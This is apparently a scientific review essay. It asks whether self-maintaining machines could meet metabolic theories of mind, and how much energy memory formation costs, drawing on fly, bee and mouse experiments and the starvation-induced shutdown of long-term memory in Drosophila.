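How much a machine would need depends on what self-maintenance has to involve. The three possible requirements, from weakest to strongest, are a variable that stands for energy or well-being, a real energy store that can run out, and a body that the machine rebuilds.

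#### A variable

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, built a small neural network of the least demanding kind. It classifies images of handwritten digits, which also affect its learning rate, the setting for how much each example changes its connections. Digits from 5 to 9 raise the rate and digits from 0 to 4 lower it. At regular intervals, for example after every 100 images, the network can accept or refuse the current digit's effect. To decide, it simulates itself on recent images at both rates and chooses the one that gives better accuracy.

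The experimenters then made the task unstable by repeatedly picking two digits and swapping their labels. With no swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate than the homeostatic one. At 500 swaps in each pass through the data, or about one for every 100 images, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to chance while the homeostatic network kept improving. A third network, whose learning rate drifted at random, performed erratically, so varying the rate was not enough by itself.

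The network faces little risk, although Man and colleagues describe it as having "skin in the game". In their published pseudocode, the network's classification of a digit determines whether its learning rate rises or falls. A 2 mistaken for a 7 therefore has the effect of a 7, whereas an animal that misjudges its food can be poisoned. The network also has no resource to conserve. A high learning rate carries no penalty, and after a turbulent period the network mostly kept its rate high, even though a lower one would probably have suited the calm that followed. The researchers did not compare it with Adam, a standard method that adjusts the size of learning steps automatically, so its advantage may come from a well-chosen learning rate and have little to do with vulnerability.

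Man and colleagues also criticise earlier homeostatic robots because their designers imposed arbitrary values on them. This criticism applies only partly to their own network, because its learning rate affects how well it works. But its designers decided that a 7 should raise the rate, and nothing in the images makes a 7 good for the network in the way that sugar is good for a fly.

If a variable is enough to play energy's role, then energy-gated memory matters because the learner's condition regulates its learning, and a program could copy this regulation completely. *Questioning computationalism* records a similar first reaction to Dennett's idea of neurons that work for their food: programmers can simulate such competition in software, and have done so for decades with genetic algorithms.

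#### A store

When a robot runs on a battery, charge it uses for learning is no longer available for its motors, and a programmer cannot remove this tradeoff by changing a number. In the Nautilus interview *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), Damasio treats this kind of vulnerability as important. He says that a computer is not at risk of dying as long as it has electricity. He thinks a machine that was vulnerable enough could develop consciousness, though not of the human kind.

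Damasio does not think self-regulation is enough for consciousness. Bacteria regulate themselves, but he holds that consciousness requires a nervous system that represents the state of its own body. A robot with a battery gauge also represents part of its own state, but few people would call the reading a feeling, so his position needs to explain the difference. When the interviewer asks about robots with bodies, Damasio says that humans are born, grow and decline, whereas a robot has a switch that always works the same way. He accepts that engineers could program decay into a robot but adds that nobody knows enough about robots.

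The fact that a machine can be restarted is a serious problem for anyone who wants one with its own energy budget. A fly dies when it uses up its reserve, but a robot that uses up its battery can be recharged and continue with its memories intact. The limited battery still gives the robot a reason to ration its learning.

If a real store of energy is what matters, energy-gated memory becomes much more important, because the animal gives up a memory to keep energy it needs for something else. The view would lose much of this support if starving flies blocked memories in response to a signal without saving much energy.

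#### A body that rebuilds itself

The most demanding proposal is a machine that also maintains its own parts. *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) describes a hypothetical solar-powered robot that moves towards light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart if the power fails. When it detects a fault in its leg, it orders a new part, checks that it is compatible, ejects the old one and installs the replacement. It has three processors, so it can replace one while the others keep running. It also inspects and repairs its shell, and it may have to recognise fake parts that would ruin it.

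Schwitzgebel argues that this robot would be autopoietic in a minimal sense and that engineers could build it with standard tools. He replies to the objection that the robot depends on deliveries by pointing out that humans also need vitamins and amino acids that their bodies cannot make. He also does not see why the repairs must be continuous or take place at several levels at once, as they do in an animal. He does not think that consciousness requires autopoiesis, but he argues that such a requirement would not exclude machines.

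The robot is more like a living thing than a battery-powered vacuum cleaner is, but unlike a cell, it gets its parts from a factory it does not maintain. Its memories could also survive its collapse if somebody had saved a copy.

### Mortal computation

In mortal computation, what a network learns could not be copied to other hardware. Kleiner traces the idea to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who proposed it in 2022 with industrial uses in mind. Ordinary computers keep software separate from hardware, so engineers can move a trained network to another machine. Hinton considered giving up this separation to save energy. A network could learn to exploit the peculiarities of one piece of hardware, but what it learned would be useless on any other piece and would be lost when the hardware failed.

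Alexander Ororbia and the neuroscientist Karl Friston turned this engineering proposal into a general account of lifelike machines in *Mortal Computation* (2023). They base the account on the free energy principle and also draw on thermodynamics, enactivism and the philosophy of life and death. They use the concept of a Markov blanket, a set of states that separates a system from its surroundings and carries all influence between them. The usual example is a cell membrane. They describe three processes: inference, which updates the system's current estimates; learning, which makes more lasting changes to the system; and selection, which shapes its structure.

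A chip that cannot pass on what it has learned is mortal in Hinton's sense, even if it is plugged into the wall and never has to find power or repair itself. Its learning can be lost, and nothing it learns helps to protect the chip. Ororbia and Friston's account comes closer to the metabolic theories because it connects learning with the work of remaining a distinct system. On that account, energy-gated memory would be just one good example of how learning and survival fit together. An organism that learned at the same rate whether fed or starving would still be mortal, and its learning would still help it survive. The gate therefore matters less under this requirement, the most lifelike one, than under the requirement of a real store.

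This approach is also most vulnerable in its emphasis on persistence. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) criticises Seth's use of the free energy principle with the example of the male funnel-web spider, which can live for decades in its den, ambushing passing prey, but has to leave and face many dangers to mate. A spider that never leaves regulates itself well but has no offspring. Godfrey-Smith is arguing against the idea that action serves prediction, but the example also counts against making self-preservation the overriding goal of a lifelike machine. Animals use their reserves for reproduction as well as survival, so even a fly that managed its energy perfectly would not always use it to stay alive.

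Kleiner thinks all these proposals leave biological naturalists with a dilemma. They may soon have to call some machines alive if they name a feature that engineers can build, but if they keep choosing whatever features machines still lack, their theory rests only on the current gaps in engineering. *Diverse Intelligence*, another response to Seth, adds that hybrids of evolved and engineered material make it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness could be made of. Researchers who want to build self-maintaining machines can welcome both points, but they face a similar difficulty because they have not settled whether a variable, a store or a self-rebuilding body is enough, so they cannot yet say which machine would count as a success.

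## How much energy does forming a memory cost?

An animal with a limited energy store has a reason to ration its learning only if learning uses a noticeable share of that store. The main evidence that it does comes from Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki, biologists at the University of Fribourg. They found first that flies laid fewer eggs when they had to learn, and later that learning shortened the flies' lives by hours. Other researchers have since converted those hours into joules, and their estimate is millions of times larger than the energy that changing the synapses should take.

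### Flies bred to learn

Mery and Kawecki bred flies that learned well. They offered flies two fruit jellies to lay eggs on, orange and pineapple, and added quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid, to one of them. Several hours later they offered both jellies without quinine and selected for flies that still avoided the fruit that had been bitter. Within 20 generations, these High-learning lines learned faster and remembered for longer than the Low-learning lines, which came from the same wild population but had not been selected. In 2003 they reported that larvae from the High-learning lines competed less well than other larvae. This is a constitutive cost, meaning one that comes with having the ability to learn, even when the animal doesn't use it.

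Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, then looked for an induced cost. They took five lines of each kind, after 57 generations, and put 50 males and 50 females from each line into each of two cages. The flies in one cage were trained daily for 24 days. For three hours each day they had a pineapple jelly and an orange jelly, one of which contained quinine. The quinine switched to the other fruit each day, so the flies had to keep reversing what they had learned. For the next three hours neither jelly contained quinine, and the researchers later counted the eggs laid in that period. For the other 18 hours the flies had only plain agar with a little yeast, which probably left them short of food. The flies in the other cage had the same jellies without quinine.

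From about the twelfth day, High-learning flies given daily lessons laid fewer eggs than High-learning flies without lessons, and the gap grew over time. The lessons made no such difference to the Low-learning flies, which were exposed to the same quinine. Stress from the quinine should have affected both kinds of fly, so it is unlikely to explain the result. About 70% of the flies survived the 24 days, with no difference between the groups.

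The drop in egg-laying may have little to do with energy. Mery and Kawecki suggested that learning might use energy that a fly could have put into eggs, but also that old memories might interfere with new ones and make it harder for a fly to decide where to lay. A fly that has repeatedly learned that each fruit is bitter may hesitate to lay at all. The timing fits interference at least as well as it fits the energy explanation. The flies' learning scores rose until about the twelfth day and then fell, just as egg-laying began to drop, while scores did not fall in flies of the same age that had not had daily lessons.

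*Learning ability and longevity* reports a trade-off in both directions. Flies selected for better learning had shorter lives, and flies selected for long life learned almost 40% less well when young. But selection for better learning did not reduce the flies' resistance to desiccation, or drying out. In their best-known experiment, Mery and Kawecki tested whether the act of forming a memory reduced this resistance.

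### Death without food or water

Mery and Kawecki (2005), in *A cost of long-term memory in Drosophila*, trained flies to associate an odour with a mechanical shock. Some had spaced training, which produces long-term memory (LTM), and others had massed training, which produces anaesthesia-resistant memory (ARM). Control flies had unpaired training. The researchers then took away the flies' food and water and recorded how long they lived.

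Fagan (2005), summarising the work for the website Alzforum, reports that the flies with LTM died four hours earlier than the controls on average, a 19% reduction in survival time. Flies with massed training lived as long as their controls. *Reinforcement learning when your life depends on it* (Jiang, Foyard and van Rossum, 2024) gives a proportionally slightly smaller loss for females, whose survival fell from 26 hours to 22.

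The massed-training result makes the experiment much more convincing. Those flies also learned to fear the odour, so neither the shocks nor learning in general can explain the earlier deaths. The cause must have been something about spaced training or the memory it leaves. Mery and Kawecki suggested that this reduced survival might help explain why evolution has kept ARM as a separate kind of memory. A memory that fades but takes less energy to form would be useful to an animal that doesn't have enough energy to form a lasting one.

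Fagan concluded that making proteins had weakened the flies. The comparison doesn't establish this, because long-term memory may differ from anesthesia-resistant memory in many ways besides needing new protein, and any of these differences could have shortened the flies' lives.

Another difficulty is that the flies in the 2005 experiment had no water. Later papers often call it a starvation experiment, but Mery and Kawecki wrote of resistance to desiccation. In other experiments, flies that had water but no food could still take a memory test after about 45 hours, roughly twice as long as the 2005 flies lived. Most of the 2005 flies therefore probably died of thirst before using up their energy reserves.

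Higher energy use could still have hastened their deaths. Insects lose water through their breathing tubes, so a fly that burns more fuel and takes in more oxygen may dry out sooner. But a fly that was more restless, or that excreted more water after training, would also have died early. The experiment shows that forming LTM, or something that goes with it, makes flies less able to withstand a severe shortage, but it doesn't measure how much energy they spent.

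### From lost hours to joules

Girard, Jiang and van Rossum (2023), in *Estimating the energy requirements for long term memory formation*, nevertheless used the lost hours to estimate the energy. They assumed that a fly dies when its energy reserve runs out, and that it uses its reserve at a steady rate $\beta$. If learning shortens its life by $\Delta l$, then learning must have used as much energy as the fly would otherwise have spent in that time. A fly that is not starving uses about 7 microwatts at 23 °C, and Girard and colleagues took the lost time to be about 4.5 hours, or 16,200 seconds:

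$$E_{\text{LTM}} = \beta\,\Delta l \approx (7\times10^{-6}\ \text{W})\times(16{,}200\ \text{s}) \approx 0.11\ \text{J}$$

Jiang and colleagues estimate that a fly uses 110 millijoules (mJ) to form a memory, with an error of 100 mJ in either direction. They take a fly's full energy reserve to be about 1 joule, so a single memory would use about a tenth of it. A well-fed fly that formed nine or ten such memories without eating would have almost no energy left.

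Flies use energy more slowly as their reserves fall, so multiplying by the initial rate may overstate the cost. The metabolic rate of flies on a restricted diet drops by some 30%, which would lower the estimate to about 80 mJ. A second complication pushes in the other direction. Flies do not all die at the moment their reserves reach zero, so Girard and colleagues also modelled a hazard, $h$, which is the risk of dying at each moment and which rises as the reserve falls. In this model, spending energy on a memory moves a fly forward by a time $\Delta t$ along its path towards starvation. If untrained flies live for an average time $l$, the average loss of life is approximately

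$$\Delta l \approx \Delta t\,\big[1 - h(0)\,l\big]$$

where $h(0)$ is the hazard at the start. (Girard and colleagues print the formula with the opposite sign, but the extreme cases they discuss fit only this version.) If well-fed flies are in no danger, $h(0)$ is zero and the flies lose the whole of $\Delta t$. If the hazard is the same at every level of reserve, $h(0)\,l$ equals 1, and a fly loses no life however much energy it spends. Between these extremes, the lost hours understate the energy cost.

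Girard and colleagues simulated 1,000 trained and 1,000 untrained flies, assuming that learning used 100 mJ of energy. The trained flies survived an average of 27.6 hours, compared with 32.3 hours for the untrained flies. From this difference, their method estimated that learning used 95 mJ. The method therefore works well if the animals die from lack of energy, but the simulation did not test it on flies that ran out of water.

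Their second estimate comes from experiments in which flies about doubled their sugar intake after spaced training. Girard and colleagues calculated that the trained flies took in an extra 42 mJ, with a standard deviation of 160 mJ. Another set of measurements gave 19 mJ, with a standard deviation of 85 mJ. Cells capture only part of the energy in sugar as ATP. At an assumed efficiency of 43%, 42 mJ of sugar yields about 20 mJ of ATP.

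They call the two estimates comparable. The 110 mJ is the total energy in the fuel, so a fair comparison should apply the same efficiency to it, which gives about 47 mJ of ATP. The estimates then differ by a factor of two to three, which is good agreement for figures this rough. But the feeding measurements vary so much that they are consistent with almost any estimate, including a much smaller one. A fly might also eat more than it needs to replace the energy it used, or draw part of that energy from its reserve without eating.

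Girard and colleagues estimated the energy per bit by assuming that the fly stores about 10 bits. It needs at least one bit to record whether to avoid the odour. It could use a few more to record how bad the odour is, and perhaps others for the surroundings, though the team had seen no evidence that flies learn to fear a place in this way. Dividing the 110 mJ per memory by 10 bits gives about 10 mJ per bit, several million times what a computer uses to store one. But nobody has measured the number of bits. If the fly stores only one, the energy per bit is 110 mJ, so the energy per memory is the more useful figure.

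### Counting the molecules

The biophysicist Jan Karbowski approached the question from the other end. Karbowski (2019), in *Metabolic constraints on synaptic learning and memory*, added up the ATP that each process uses at a single synapse in a rat's brain. By far the largest item in plasticity was phosphorylation, the work of the kinases, which uses one ATP molecule for each phosphate group they attach to a protein. The total rate is

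$$N\big[(1-x)\,r_r M + x\,r_a M^{*}\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of proteins on the receiving side of the synapse, about 10,000, and $x$ is the fraction that becomes highly active during plasticity, about 10%. A resting protein has $M=5$ sites that can take a phosphate group, and each takes one $r_r=0.15$ times a minute. In an active protein, $M^{*}$ of the sites do so at a faster rate $r_a$, about 300 times a minute. With one fast site per active protein, the formula gives about 310,000 ATP molecules a minute, and with three it gives about 910,000.

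| Process at one rat synapse | ATP molecules per minute |
|---|---|
| Ordinary signalling | 8,400,000 |
| Phosphorylation during plasticity | 310,000–910,000 |
| Renewing actin, the internal scaffolding | 8,100 |
| Pumping out calcium | 6,000 |
| Replacing proteins | 3,700 |

In total, plasticity typically used 4.0% to 11.2% as much energy as the synapse's fast signalling. Karbowski's models of synaptic memory also suggested that storing a new memory usually adds only a small fraction to the energy a synapse uses to keep old ones.

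The least certain number is $r_a$, because it had almost never been measured for any protein but one. Karbowski therefore calculated an upper limit by assuming that every site on every protein is highly active. Phosphorylation would then use 15 million ATP molecules a minute, nearly twice as much as signalling. His typical figures could be too low by a factor of about 16 to 50, but not by much more.

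Girard and colleagues used a rate of 3 million ATP molecules a minute, which matches another of Karbowski's extreme cases, in which every protein is active at one site. Over an hour this comes to about 9 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) per synapse. If learning changes 1,000 synapses, it uses about 9 nanojoules (nJ, billionths of a joule). The gap between this and the estimate from survival is

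$$\frac{110\ \text{mJ}}{9\ \text{nJ}} \approx 1.2\times10^{7}$$

or seven orders of magnitude. In the February 2023 version of their note, Girard and colleagues put it at three orders of magnitude, which must be a slip, since their own figures give seven. The correction matters a great deal. Researchers might close a gap of a thousand by finding that learning changes more synapses than they thought, and for longer. A gap of ten million is much harder to close in this way. The fly would have to change about 12 billion synapses for an hour, or 3 million for each of its roughly 4,000 Kenyon cells, when its whole brain has only tens of millions.

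Even the smaller estimate of 20 mJ of ATP is about two million times too large for 1,000 synapses. Karbowski's typical rates would widen the gap, because they are three to ten times lower than the rate Girard and colleagues used.

Protein synthesis can't make up the difference either. By Karbowski's figures, the protein on the receiving side of a rat synapse contains about 10 million amino acids, and a cell uses four ATP molecules to join each one to the chain. Making all of this protein would take only about 2 pJ. Fly synapses differ from rat synapses, but hardly by enough to change the conclusion.

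The two approaches also differ on which memories should take the most energy. Girard and colleagues point out that phosphorylation is more typical of the early phase of LTP, which is supposed to use little energy, than of the energy-intensive late phase. The flies used extra energy to form the memory that needs new protein, but in Karbowski's estimates, making new protein is one of the smallest uses of energy.

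### What could fill the gap

The brain may do extra work while a memory stabilises. In mammals, groups of neurons that were active during an experience become active again afterwards. This replay helps the memory last, and Girard and colleagues note that flies may do something similar. Replay would increase the energy used for signalling across many cells, including those whose synapses do not change.

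Replay alone could probably not account for the missing 110 mJ, though. If a fly's brain uses 20% of the body's energy, as a resting human's does, it would run on about 1.4 microwatts, and 110 mJ would power it for 22 hours. Replay would therefore have to double the brain's energy use for nearly a day, which was about as long as the trained flies lived. Karbowski cites imaging experiments in which stimulation raised the brain's metabolic rate by only about 10%. An increase of that size over 22 hours would use about 11 mJ, a tenth of the missing energy.

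The rest of the body is a better candidate, because it uses so much more energy. Spread over 22 hours, 110 mJ would raise the fly's total metabolic rate by only about 20%. A trained fly might use this much extra energy by walking more, resting less or staying in a state of alarm. Girard and colleagues concede that the unpaired controls in the 2005 experiment may not have completely ruled out such changes. But the results of massed training are evidence against a general effect of stress, because those flies had also learned that the odour meant shocks and they lived as long as controls. Any change in the body would have to be specific to spaced training.

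It is also possible that most of the gap does not exist. If the flies died of thirst, multiplying the lost hours by a metabolic rate does not measure the energy they used. The feeding estimate does not depend on how the flies died, but it is so imprecise that the true amount of energy could be much smaller. At present, the 100 mJ figure is best treated as the energy a fly seems to lose after spaced training, not the energy used to change its synapses.

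Girard and colleagues propose a test that could distinguish between these explanations. Experimenters could teach flies either one association or two and compare how much energy the flies use. If learning the second association doubles the energy use, the energy probably goes into synapses. If it adds little, the energy use more likely comes from a general state that the training produces.

### Bees that drink more

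A more direct approach is to measure how much energy the whole animal uses after it learns. Watrobska, Codd and colleagues (2026) tried this with two experiments in *No detectable evidence for metabolic costs of long-term memory formation in honeybees*. They strapped each bee into a small tube and presented an odour followed by a drop of sugar water eight times, ten minutes apart. Trained bees still extended their tongues in response to the odour three days later.

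In the first experiment, the bees then had free access to sugar water and plain water for 20 hours. Trained bees drank 1.3 times as much sugar water as controls, but no more plain water. The difference appeared about five hours after training, around the time of a second wave of gene activity that honeybees need to form lasting memories.

Three problems weaken that result. The controls received the same amount of sugar during training but never entered the apparatus or smelled the odour, so those experiences, rather than memory, might explain the extra drinking. Bees that remembered the odour better did not drink more. Fewer than half of the bees were still under observation at the end of the 20 hours, because some had died, some had crawled out of reach of the tubes, and some had emptied them.

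The amount is also suspiciously large. The trained bees drank about 11 microlitres more of a 40% sugar solution, and the sugar in that extra volume contains roughly 87 joules. This is about 2,000 times the extra energy that Girard and colleagues calculated for flies, although a honeybee weighs only about 100 times as much as a fly. Bees can carry sugar in their crops without digesting it, so much of what these bees drank was probably not fuel for memory.

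In the second experiment, Watrobska and colleagues measured the carbon dioxide that groups of five bees gave off before training and at intervals afterwards. They added a control group that received the odour and the sugar five minutes apart. An hour after training, carbon dioxide output had risen by 15% in trained bees and by 4% in both control groups. At four hours it had fallen by 1% in trained bees, 18% in the unpaired controls and 28% in the other controls. At 24 hours it was 8% above the starting level in trained bees and 2% below it in the controls.

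None of these differences was statistically significant, but all were in the direction expected if learning uses energy. In one analysis, training raised output by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 19. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that learning uses a substantial amount of energy. It gives less support to the idea that the bees burned all the extra sugar, since an increase of 30% lies outside that range.

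Watrobska and colleagues also cite mixed results from other experiments on bees. One group found that training reduced survival in honeybees, but Watrobska and colleagues' own work in 2024 found no trade-off between learning and reproductive success in bumblebees. Amdam, Fennern and colleagues (2010), in *Honeybee Associative Learning Performance and Metabolic Stress Resilience Are Positively Associated*, found that honeybees that learned better also withstood metabolic stress better. This result is compatible with memory formation using energy, because it compares different bees. A healthy bee could be good at both and still use energy to form each memory, just as rich people often have both larger houses and larger cars.

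Training affected lifespan in a parasitoid wasp, which lays its eggs on other insects, regardless of diet. *Poor adult nutrition impairs learning and memory in a parasitoid wasp* presents this as evidence that learning has a physiological cost. But if that cost were only a shortage of energy, a better diet should reduce it.

### Massed training uses energy too

The 2005 experiment led many researchers to treat ARM as using almost no energy. Jiang and colleagues, for example, assumed in their model that it uses none. But survival is a very coarse measure. At 7 microwatts, a fly uses about 25 mJ an hour, so a memory that used 1 mJ would shorten its life by less than two and a half minutes. Nobody could detect this among flies that die at different times over many hours. Yet 1 mJ is about 100,000 times the 9 nJ that the molecular estimate gives for 1,000 synapses.

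In December 2025, Pavlowsky and colleagues reported that massed training makes mushroom body neurons use more energy. They measured ATP in these neurons with a fluorescent protein, then added sodium azide, a poison that stops mitochondria from making ATP. The faster the cells were using ATP, the faster its level would fall. It fell faster in flies given massed training than in flies given the odour and shocks separately.

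The extra ATP came from the fats this memory depends on. When the researchers reduced an enzyme that breaks down fatty acids in these neurons, massed training no longer raised their ATP use.

More energy could even improve memory. Mitochondria constantly divide and fuse, so Pavlowsky and colleagues could make them larger by reducing a protein they need to divide. The neurons then used more ATP even without learning, and the flies remembered better after massed training. This improvement disappeared when the researchers also kept fatty acids out of the mitochondria. But larger mitochondria made memory worse after spaced training, probably because they move less easily to the parts of the cell that need them.

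These results are good evidence that ARM takes energy to form, but they do not show that it takes as much as LTM. The method measures the relative rate of ATP use in certain cells during a short recording, and the researchers did not measure how long the flies lived. A brief rise in ATP use in a few thousand neurons could easily be too small to affect survival.

More puzzlingly, the same method showed no increase after spaced training, which produces the kind of memory thought to need more energy. Earlier work had found that neurons in the mushroom body consume more pyruvate for an extended period after such training. The extra ATP use might occur at another time or in another part of the cell. But the two kinds of memory do not rank the same way by measured energy use in these neurons as they do by their effect on survival.

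### Fuel use as learning proceeds

Other methods can detect changes in the brain that are far too small to measurably affect survival. Roussel, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *In vivo autofluorescence lifetime imaging of spatial metabolic heterogeneities and learning-induced changes*, measured the natural glow of NADH, a molecule that carries electrons from the breakdown of food to the mitochondria. After a pulse of light, NADH glows for about 0.4 nanoseconds if it is free and longer if it is attached to a protein. A lower share of free NADH usually means a cell is relying more on its mitochondria and less on glycolysis.

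Roussel and colleagues gave flies a single training session and looked at two types of Kenyon cell. In α/β neurons, which support memories that last for hours or longer, the free share was 0.718 in trained flies and 0.735 in unpaired controls. In γ neurons, which support immediate memory, there was no significant difference. The shift in α/β neurons was barely significant (p = 0.0499) and smaller than the typical variation between flies. They call for further work to confirm that it exists.

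Reducing the enzyme that turns alanine into pyruvate in α/β neurons prevented training from producing the shift. That fits the theory that glia supply these neurons with alanine as fuel. But the reduction also lowered the free share in untrained flies, so it may have altered the cells' metabolism in other ways. We can also infer little from this experiment about how much energy long-term memory requires, because a single training session does not produce long-term memory and the measurement shows the balance between two ways of making ATP, not the amount made.

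Xue, Rezayat and colleagues tracked neurons' glucose use in mice as they learned to find water in a maze (*Learning Shapes the Energy Cost of Neural Tasks*, 2026). They gave the neurons a protein whose fluorescence tracks the glucose inside the cell. That glucose level falls when neurons use glucose faster than they take it in, so a steeper fall indicates greater consumption. The mice took more than a minute to reach the water on the first trial, but less than 20 seconds within a few trials. Glucose in the hippocampus fell much more sharply on the first trial than on later ones, even after the researchers accounted for the later trials being shorter.

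After 15 trials, Xue and colleagues blocked the shortest route. The mice again took more than a minute, and their glucose consumption rose. Their overall neural activity, measured through calcium, did not change significantly. The extra glucose might therefore have gone into changing synapses, though an average over many neurons could miss a change in which ones were active.

The same pattern appeared over several days in mice that learned to reach for a pellet with one paw. As their success rate rose from 20% to 50%, neurons in the motor cortex used less glucose for each successful reach. The hippocampus, which this task does not depend on in the same way, showed no such change.

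Xue and colleagues also used drugs to try to separate the stages of learning. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors prevented both the early rise in glucose use and the learning itself. The researchers think the early rise probably reflects the energy used for new plasticity. But the drug also abolished the fall in glucose when mice watched moving stripes, so it may simply have reduced signalling. When the researchers blocked protein synthesis after each of the first three sessions, the mice learned more slowly and their glucose use during the task stayed high. New proteins thus seem to help the brain perform the task with less energy afterwards. The experiment does not show how much energy it takes to make these proteins, because the researchers measured glucose while the mice were reaching, not while their neurons were rebuilding synapses.

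The total energy these mice used on the task fell, even though stronger synapses should make signalling use more energy. This may be because fewer neurons had to take part or because each fired at more useful moments. A memory could then save some of the energy it took to form, and an animal that used it often enough might save more than that. A fly that loses its food and water straight after training has no time to make up the energy.

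## Do starving animals stop forming costly memories?

A fly that has gone a day without food has even less energy to spare for a lasting memory. In January 2013, *Science* published two papers on hungry flies. One, from Paris, reported that starving flies stop forming long-term memory of a shock. The other, from Tokyo, reported that hungry flies form long-term memory more easily than fed ones. The results are compatible because the Tokyo flies had fasted for less time and had food after their training.

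### The memory that starving flies keep

Plaçais and Preat (2013), in *To Favor Survival Under Food Shortage, the Brain Disables Costly Memory*, gave flies only water for 21 hours before spaced training and for 24 hours after it. At the end, the flies still avoided the odour that had been paired with shock. To identify the kind of memory involved, Plaçais and Preat used treatments that each impair only one kind.

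Fed flies with mutations in *crammer* or *tequila*, two genes that LTM requires, did much worse than normal fed flies a day after spaced training, but starved mutants did as well as normal starved flies. Cycloheximide, which blocks protein synthesis, also lowered the scores of fed flies but not starved ones. The drug pCPA, which stops flies from making serotonin and impairs anaesthesia-resistant memory (ARM), lowered the scores of starved flies but not fed ones. Spaced training, which gives fed flies LTM, had therefore given starved flies ARM instead.

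The pCPA result is important because the other three results depend on finding no effect in starved flies, and an experiment can miss a real effect if it is too small. Plaçais and Preat also tested whether each treatment affected fed and starved flies differently. All four did, although three of the four p-values were between 0.02 and 0.05. No single test is conclusive alone, but all four would be unlikely to point the same way by chance.

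A meal of sugar just before training restored LTM, so starvation had not damaged the machinery for forming it. The change seems to lie in two pairs of dopamine neurons, called MV1 and MP1. In fed flies, calcium in these neurons rises and falls in a slow, regular rhythm after spaced training, and this rhythm allows LTM to form. In starved flies, the rhythm almost disappeared. The neurons were also less active than usual in untrained starved flies, so hunger had affected them before training began.

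Plaçais and Preat then artificially activated the neurons. They gave flies an ion channel that opens above 28 °C in three pairs of dopamine neurons, including MV1 and MP1. They trained the flies at 25 °C and blew air at 31 °C over them for the first minute of each rest, which is long enough to start the rhythm and keep it going for 15 to 30 minutes. The starved flies now formed a memory that cycloheximide impaired, which means it was LTM. Flies heated the same way, but with the channel suppressed in those three pairs, did not form LTM.

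Finally, the researchers took away both food and water after training and timed the flies' deaths. Flies made to form LTM died about 30% sooner than flies given the same training and heating without the activation. Activating the neurons without training did not shorten life, and activating them during unpaired training, in which the shocks and odours came separately, did not significantly shorten it. The harm came only when the flies learned the link between odour and shock while the neurons were active.

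Experiments on starving animals can mislead because the weakest animals die before the test. Okray and Waddell warn that few flies survive 16 hours without food before training and another 24 hours after it. If forming LTM kills starving flies, some may have formed it and died, leaving only flies with ARM to be counted. But Plaçais and Preat forced starving flies to form LTM, and enough survived to show that memory the next day. Selective deaths also don't easily explain the missing rhythm in the dopamine neurons.

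### A saving or a side effect?

Plaçais and Preat conclude that the shutdown is an adaptation that prevents a starving fly from spending energy it needs to survive. Their experiment shows convincingly that starving flies don't form aversive LTM and that they die sooner if made to form it. So the shutdown prolongs a fly's life, at least in a tube without food or water. It is less certain that the shutdown does this by saving energy, or that it evolved for that reason.

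As in Mery and Kawecki's 2005 experiment, the flies had no water during the survival test, so some may have died of thirst. They did have water while they fasted before training. The size of the effect fits an energy shortage reasonably well. Forming LTM shortened the starved flies' remaining life by about 30%, against 19% for the fed flies of 2005, and if it uses a fixed amount of energy, it should take a larger share of a smaller reserve. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, and neither measured how much energy the flies used. Repeating the survival test with water available would be much more informative.

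Forcing the neurons might also have made the memory take more energy to form than it naturally would. This can't be the whole explanation, because the flies in the 2005 study formed LTM without forcing and also died early.

A more serious possibility is that flies lose LTM as a by-product of another effect of hunger on the same neurons. *A Fly's Eye View of Natural and Drug Reward* explains that activity in MP1 keeps well-fed flies from acting on their memories of food. In hungry flies, the signalling molecule NPF quiets MP1, and the flies then follow smells they have learned to link with sugar. A hungry fly therefore benefits from a quiet MP1 for a reason unrelated to the energy that memory uses. If LTM happens to need an active MP1, the fly would lose it whether or not this saved any energy.

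One finding counts against this explanation. When hungry flies learn from a nutritious sugar, the rhythm in MP1 becomes faster and more regular half an hour later. These neurons can evidently still oscillate in hungry flies, and they do so after a meal but not after a shock, as one would expect if flies form LTM only when they have enough energy for it. Still, natural selection could have shaped the circuit mainly to guide feeding and only later, or only slightly, to save energy.

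To show that the shutdown is an adaptation, biologists would have to show that flies with it leave more offspring than flies without it when food is scarce. Plaçais and Preat cite a result from artificial selection. Males from lines with better LTM and worse ARM had shorter lives, while males from lines with worse LTM and better ARM had longer ones. This supports a trade-off between memory and lifespan, but it concerns inherited differences in ability, whereas the shutdown is a change within a single fly.

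The metabolic argument about minds requires only that the state of an animal's energy reserve regulate its learning. A sugar meal restored LTM in flies, which is good evidence that something like this happens in them. Di Paolo's notion of adaptivity also requires that the response counter the danger. Flies that do not form LTM survive longer, which supports this, but the evidence is limited because the flies were tested without water.

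### What a shorter fast does

Flies need several spaced lessons to form a long-term memory of a shock but only one to form a long-term memory of sugar. This might be because sugar is more effective for training, or because experimenters always make flies hungry before teaching them about sugar. In *Fasting launches CRTC to facilitate long-term memory formation in Drosophila*, the Tokyo researchers Hirano, Masuda and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of hunger by making flies hungry before a single lesson with a shock. The flies remembered it a day later, and the memory required new protein.

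Hirano and Saitoe (2013), in *Hunger and memory; CRTC coordinates long-term memory with the physiological state, hunger*, set out when this works. A fast of 9 to 16 hours before the lesson helped, but a fast of 20 to 24 hours did not. Flies that also went without food after the lesson lost the benefit. With these limits, the two laboratories' results fit together:

| Time without food before training | Training with shocks | Food after training? | LTM a day later? |
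|---|---|---|---|
| None | One lesson | Yes | No |
| 9–16 hours | One lesson | Yes | Yes |
| 9–16 hours | One lesson | No | No |
| 20–24 hours | One lesson | Yes | No |
| None | Spaced lessons | Yes | Yes |
| 21 hours | Spaced lessons | No | No |

The Paris flies both fasted longer and got no food after training, so the table does not show which of these stopped them from forming LTM. Sugar just before training restored LTM, but it would have changed both the flies' condition during training and their energy supply in the hours that followed. A useful missing experiment would give flies spaced training after a 21-hour fast and feed them immediately afterwards.

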